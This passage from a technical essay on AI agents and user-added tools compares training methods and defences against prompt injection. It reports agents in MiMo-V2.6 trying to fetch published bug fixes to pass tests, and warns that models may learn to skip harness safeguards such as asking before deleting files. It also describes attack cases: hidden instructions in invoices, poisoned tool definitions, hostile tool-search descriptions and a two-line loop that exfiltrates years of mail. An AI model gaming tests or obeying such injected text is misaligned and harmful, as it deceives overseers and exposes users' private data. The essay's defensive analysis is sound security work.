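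Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a third party's instructions. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. The README files that coding agents follow raise the same problem. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes helpful third-party instructions and plans that change during the task, so it should be a harder test for these designs than AgentDojo.

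### Labels for a stranger's tool

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must also specify and maintain the policies, and that frequent approval requests could wear users down. Willison doubts that ordinary users can think through security policies, and hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

Defaults are easier to choose for a fixed set of tools. The assistant's maker knows that `search_mail` returns strangers' text and that `send_mail` sends data out, so it can write those rules once for every customer. It can't do the same for `read_invoice`, which the firm added, because it knows nothing about that tool. The firm could label the tool itself, but the host would have no more reason to trust those labels than the annotations that MCP servers already provide.

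The host can still choose safe labels without the firm's help. It can treat everything that `read_invoice` returns as untrusted, apply the invoice's reader limits to the result, and count the firm as a recipient of every argument. These defaults are secure if the firm is the only outsider that receives the data, but they lead to more blocked calls and more questions for the illustrator.

Labels fail if a tool secretly sends data to someone else, as postmark-mcp did, because they work only if the system knows where each tool sends its data. For local tools, this also requires confining their network access.

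CaMeL also requires the format of a tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle them before any are returned. The definition of `read_invoice` specifies only its input. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add result formats to all the tool descriptions in their tests, which they consider a modest, one-time job. That is reasonable for a stable set of tools, but on an open host someone would have to do it for every new tool and again whenever a tool changed.

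Tool definitions are a more serious gap. Costa and colleagues assume they are trustworthy, and so does CaMeL, whose privileged model has to read them to write its program. An instruction to collect the client list, placed in the currency converter's definition, would therefore reach the one model these designs are meant to protect. IsolateGPT confines most of an app's instructions to that app's spoke, but the hub also reads app descriptions when planning, and Wu and colleagues assume someone has vetted them. A host that uses any of these designs still has to review each new definition before the planning model reads it, and pin the approved version.

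## Can one system have both well-trained tools and open extension?

A developer who controls the tools can train the model on them and choose safe defaults. A user who adds a tool loses some of both benefits. Developers have tried to reduce this loss by training models on thousands of different tools, by offering tools as functions that the model's own code can call, and by improving the model and its tools together. A host can also accept a stranger's tool but give it less authority.

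### Thousands of practice tools

Moonshot AI took the first approach with Kimi K2, an open model from 2025. It collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It gave thousands of simulated agents different sets of these tools and wrote tasks for each agent, with success criteria. One model played the user, and a simulator answered the tool calls, sometimes with partial failures. Another model graded the attempts, and only the successful ones became training examples. For programming tasks, Moonshot AI also ran real code in sandboxes.

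With that much variety, a model gains little by memorising which name goes with which function. Lv and colleagues also altered training examples to discourage this memorisation, but on a much smaller scale.

Kimi K3, the 2026 successor to K2, handles large collections of tools about as well as the best closed models of its time. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scored 84.2 on MCP Atlas, compared with 84.7 for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Toolathlon-Verified, which has long tasks across several applications, K3 scored 73.2, Claude Fable 5 scored 77.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.9. K3 is also much larger than K2 and has a new architecture, so we can't tell from these scores how much the practice tools contributed.

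K3 still depends on the software around it, as its failed edits in OpenHands showed. Its output can also become unstable if a harness doesn't pass K3's earlier reasoning back to it, so Kimi recommends using a harness that has been verified as compatible.

A more direct test is whether a model learns to look at a definition before using it. *Harness-S* (2026) brings other harnesses into training for tasks where the model's ordinary attempts fail. After this training, the model looked up a function's input format before first using it in 67.6% of attempts, compared with 38.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22.9% before training. It still skipped this step in about a third of attempts.

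### Does practice in several harnesses carry over?

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that models trained in four deliberately simple harnesses also improved in three harnesses not used in training. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, their average success rate in those three rose from about 50% at an earlier stage of the training run to 66%. Some of this gain may come from better programming in general, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses also narrowed, which suggests that the models became less dependent on particular tools.

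Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found almost no such benefit. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four harnesses and tested both in a fifth. One version scored 0.03 points lower than the same model before reinforcement learning and the other scored 0.13 points higher, but neither change was statistically significant. Switching between the four training harnesses changed the success rate by up to 7.13 points.

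The two results may be compatible. Le and colleagues' model solved only about 6% of the test tasks and learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts at 183 tasks. The MiMo models were far stronger and made new attempts throughout training. *SKT* (2026), whose result falls in between, trained models to use written skills in one harness, and they kept 50% to 58% of the possible gain in another. Practice with varied tools therefore seems to help with new ones, but developers should measure how much it helps.

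### Polar and unmodified harnesses

A developer can also train a model directly in the product where people will use it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe a system that does this without changing the harness:

1. The harness sends its requests to a proxy instead of its usual model.
2. The proxy translates each request and forwards it to the model in training.
3. It records the exact tokens the model produces, along with their probabilities, and returns the answer in the format the harness expects.
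4. When the task ends, tests score the result, and Polar assembles the recorded exchanges into training examples.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in each of four harnesses and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each copy solved.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
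|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tools and conventions. Qwen Code comes from the model's own developer, so the model had less to learn there. For this small model, choosing a familiar harness was still more effective than adapting to an unfamiliar one, since even after training it did worse in Codex than it had in Qwen Code with no extra training.

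Polar can register MCP servers in a harness before training begins. A company with an open model could therefore train it to use the tools its employees have added. This wouldn't help the illustrator, who has neither the model's weights nor a way to score thousands of practice invoices.

Training in a finished product also has a safety problem. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that such products contain safeguards and instructions that the reward doesn't measure, so a model may learn to ignore them. Polar's programming runs based the reward on tests of the finished code. If a harness told the model to ask before deleting files, the model would get the same reward for deleting them without asking, as long as the tests passed.

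### New tools as a code library

Another approach is to train the model thoroughly in one general skill, writing code, and present each new tool as a function. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* calls this programmatic tool calling. Cloudflare's Code Mode, which Anthropic names as an inspiration, likewise presents MCP tools to the model as a code library.

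Suppose the illustrator asks how much each supplier charged this year. With Anthropic's version, the request would go like this:

1. The host's developer has marked `search_mail` and `read_invoice` as tools that code may call, and Anthropic's service turns their definitions into Python functions.
2. The model writes a program that finds the invoices, passes each one to `read_invoice` and adds up the amounts.
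3. The program runs in a sandbox. Whenever it calls one of the functions, it pauses, and the host receives a normal tool request with a note that it came from code. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the program.
4. The program prints a total for each supplier, and only this output enters the model's context.

On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Anthropic's figures don't separate familiar tools from new ones, so they show that code is an efficient way to call tools, but not that it removes the advantage of trained-in ones.

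As with CaMeL, the model needs to know the format of a tool's results before it writes the code, so Anthropic advises developers to describe the output in the tool's definition. Developers can also add sample calls, which raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's tests of tools with complicated arguments. A reviewer checking a stranger's tool then has more text to read.

### A check at every function call

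Programmatic calling can keep an attacker's text away from the model. If the program prints only numbers, an instruction hidden in an invoice never enters the context. But the program might also print suppliers' names, and an attacker can put an instruction in a name. The model might also print a whole invoice to find out why its program failed. This separation is weaker than CaMeL's, which stops the planning model from reading any untrusted values.

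The model also can't catch problems in intermediate results it doesn't read. A model that read each result might flag an invoice for ten times the usual amount, but a program would add it to the total. Anthropic recommends ordinary calls for tasks in which the model should reason about every intermediate result.

Code can also combine tools quickly and in ways nobody planned. If an earlier message had deceived the model, it might write this:

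```python
for mail in search_mail("", since="2020-01-01"):
    read_invoice(document=mail.body)
```

These two lines would send almost seven years of correspondence to the invoice firm. If the host asked the illustrator to approve the program as a whole, one click could release thousands of messages. The host therefore has to check each function call as it arrives, using the same argument rules it applies to the model's direct calls. Anthropic's design allows this because every call still reaches the host. The host can also use the note about a call's origin to set stricter limits for code, such as 20 invoices per task.

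Three other precautions follow from the way code works:

- **No other way out.** If the sandbox has its own network access or passwords, the program can avoid the checked functions altogether.
- **Labels that survive processing.** A program can join, split or encode text, so a host that searches arguments for private phrases will miss some. It should either track every value, as CaMeL does, or treat everything leaving the program as a mixture of everything that went in.
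- **No irreversible steps.** If the host blocks the fourteenth call, the first thirteen have already happened. Anthropic suggests opening tools to code when repeating a call is safe, which fits `read_invoice` but not `send_mail`.

### Loading definitions only when needed

A host with many tools has to fit their definitions into the model's context. In one of Anthropic's examples, 58 tools from five servers took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Tool search gives the model a single search tool instead, and the host adds a tool's full definition only when a search finds that tool.

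In a set-up with more than 50 tools, this cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic puts the saving at 85%, although these numbers give 89%. With large tool libraries, accuracy on MCP tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The gain was much smaller for the newer of these two 2025 models, so current models may benefit less.

Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools in the context at all times. A host could keep the tools the model was trained on there and load user-added ones on request. The model would then always have the tools it uses best, and the currency converter's poisoned description wouldn't be in the context while the model answered an email.

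However, attackers can also exploit tool search. It matches names and descriptions, so a hostile author could write a description that fits almost any query, much as the description of Expedia's plugin once covered every travel question. An invoice could also contain an instruction to search for a tool that deletes mail. Before a task starts, the host should therefore decide which tools the task may use. It should then search only among those and check each pinned definition before loading it. The illustrator has only five tools and doesn't need tool search to save space, but may still want it to keep `read_invoice` out of unrelated tasks.

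### Training the model and its tools together

A developer can also change the tools to suit the model while training the model to use them. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes one such method, HarnessAdapt-RL. A stronger model reads records of the trained model's attempts to repair software and looks for recurring problems. It then proposes new tools or new hooks, which are code that gives the trained model feedback as it works.

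The system tests each proposal against the current tools on the same tasks. It measures how many attempts succeed and how many are usable for training, since the model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all succeed or all fail. It keeps a proposal only if one of these rates improves and neither gets worse. The model then trains with the updated tools, and its new attempts guide the next proposals.

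Early proposals added tools that limited how much text a search returned and made edits without error-prone shell commands. When the model later began to run fewer tests, the stronger model changed the repair-preparation tool so that it ran the relevant tests automatically.

The trained 9-billion-parameter model also received written hints about repair strategies during training but not in the final tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench.

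| Model and tools in the final test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain shell | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Trained alone, plain shell | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| Trained with hints, plain shell | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Trained with hints, given the evolved tools afterwards | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL, with its evolved tools | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL, evolved tools removed | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |

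HarnessAdapt-RL beat training the model alone by 9.8, 12.6 and 6.4 points, but part of that gain came from the hints. Removing the evolved tools and hooks lowered its scores by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. Without them, the model did about as well as the one trained with hints and a plain shell. Specialised training therefore didn't make this model worse with plain tools, which is encouraging for combining such training with an open interface.

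The table also gives an estimate of how much a model gains from training on its tools. The evolved tools raised the scores of a model that had never used them by 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points. The gains were 2.4 to 2.8 points larger for the model trained with the tools. A new tool can therefore be useful immediately, and training adds a modest further benefit.

That estimate comes from one small model on one kind of work, with only one training run per set-up. Larger models can benefit from evolved tools too. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), Kimi K3 with an evolved harness and no further training improved its score on unseen planning tasks from 0.402 to 0.451 and used fewer than half as many steps.

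HarnessAdapt-RL uses two rates to decide whether to accept a tool, and neither measures security. A tool that downloaded the published fix for a bug would raise the success rate. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that its own agents tried to do this, and that its developers responded by cutting off network access and removing leaked answers from the test environments. Evolved tools also need review before release, even though no outsider wrote them.

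### Two levels of authority

Even with these training methods, the host doesn't know what a stranger's code does with an invoice, so it can give user-added tools less authority by default. The company wrote the code of its four tools and tested the model with them, but did neither for `read_invoice`. Those differences, rather than the training itself, are the reason for the lower default.

But the company's tools aren't harmless, and `search_mail` returns strangers' text whoever wrote it. The host therefore has to limit what the model may do after reading such text, as well as what each tool may do. If $P_0$ is the set of calls that the task's policy permits, $C$ is the set of sources whose text is in the context and $P_s$ is the set of calls still permitted without a question after the model has read text from source *s*, the host runs a call unasked only if it belongs to

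$$P_0 \cap \bigcap_{s \in C} P_s$$

Each new source can remove permissions but never add any. For the illustrator's bookkeeping, the defaults might look like this:

| | The company's four tools | `read_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Always in the context | Pinned, and loaded only for bookkeeping |
| What it may receive | Whatever the task's policy allows | Only attachments the illustrator has approved for the firm |
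| Its results | Untrusted if outsiders wrote any of the text | Always untrusted |
| Calls from generated code | Searching, reading and adding to the ledger | At most 20 per task |
| After a change | Works as soon as the company has tested it | Stops until someone approves the new definition |

Suppose December's invoices include the one with hidden instructions. The host runs `search_mail` without asking the user, but the results contain strangers' text, so the host now asks before sending email to any new address and blocks access to files outside the accounts folder. It lists the three attachments and asks once whether it may send them to the firm. `read_invoice` processes them, and the model adds the amounts to the ledger while the host keeps the old version.

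If the model then follows the hidden instructions, it can't open the tax returns. If it tries to email the ledger instead, the host shows the illustrator the unfamiliar address and the file. If the firm's server requests the whole email thread, the host refuses, because the illustrator approved only attachments. These checks would not stop an inflated amount from reaching the ledger.

Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and suggests writing explicit limits into the system prompt or an `AGENTS.md` file. That may help, but given Uppala's results, the host should enforce these limits itself.

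### What users lose

The most obvious loss is unattended work. The assistant can't process invoices overnight if it has to wait for the illustrator to approve the attachments. A standing rule that approves attachments from regular suppliers would solve this, but if an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox, the assistant would process invoices sent from it without asking the illustrator.

Users also lose some of the benefit of a better tool. Suppose another firm offers a mail tool that can schedule and recall messages. Under these defaults, every message sent with it would need approval, while replies to regular suppliers through the company's simpler `send_mail` would not. Many users would keep the built-in tool just to avoid the approval requests. The company would gain an advantage over its competitors from its own security rule, whether or not it intended this.

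A fair host would have a way to give an added tool more authority independently of the company's commercial interests. An employer or independent reviewer could examine the code, pin the version and grant specific permissions, such as sending to saved contacts. A long record without incidents shouldn't be enough, as postmark-mcp showed. Some limits would have to stay on remote tools, because their code can change after review.
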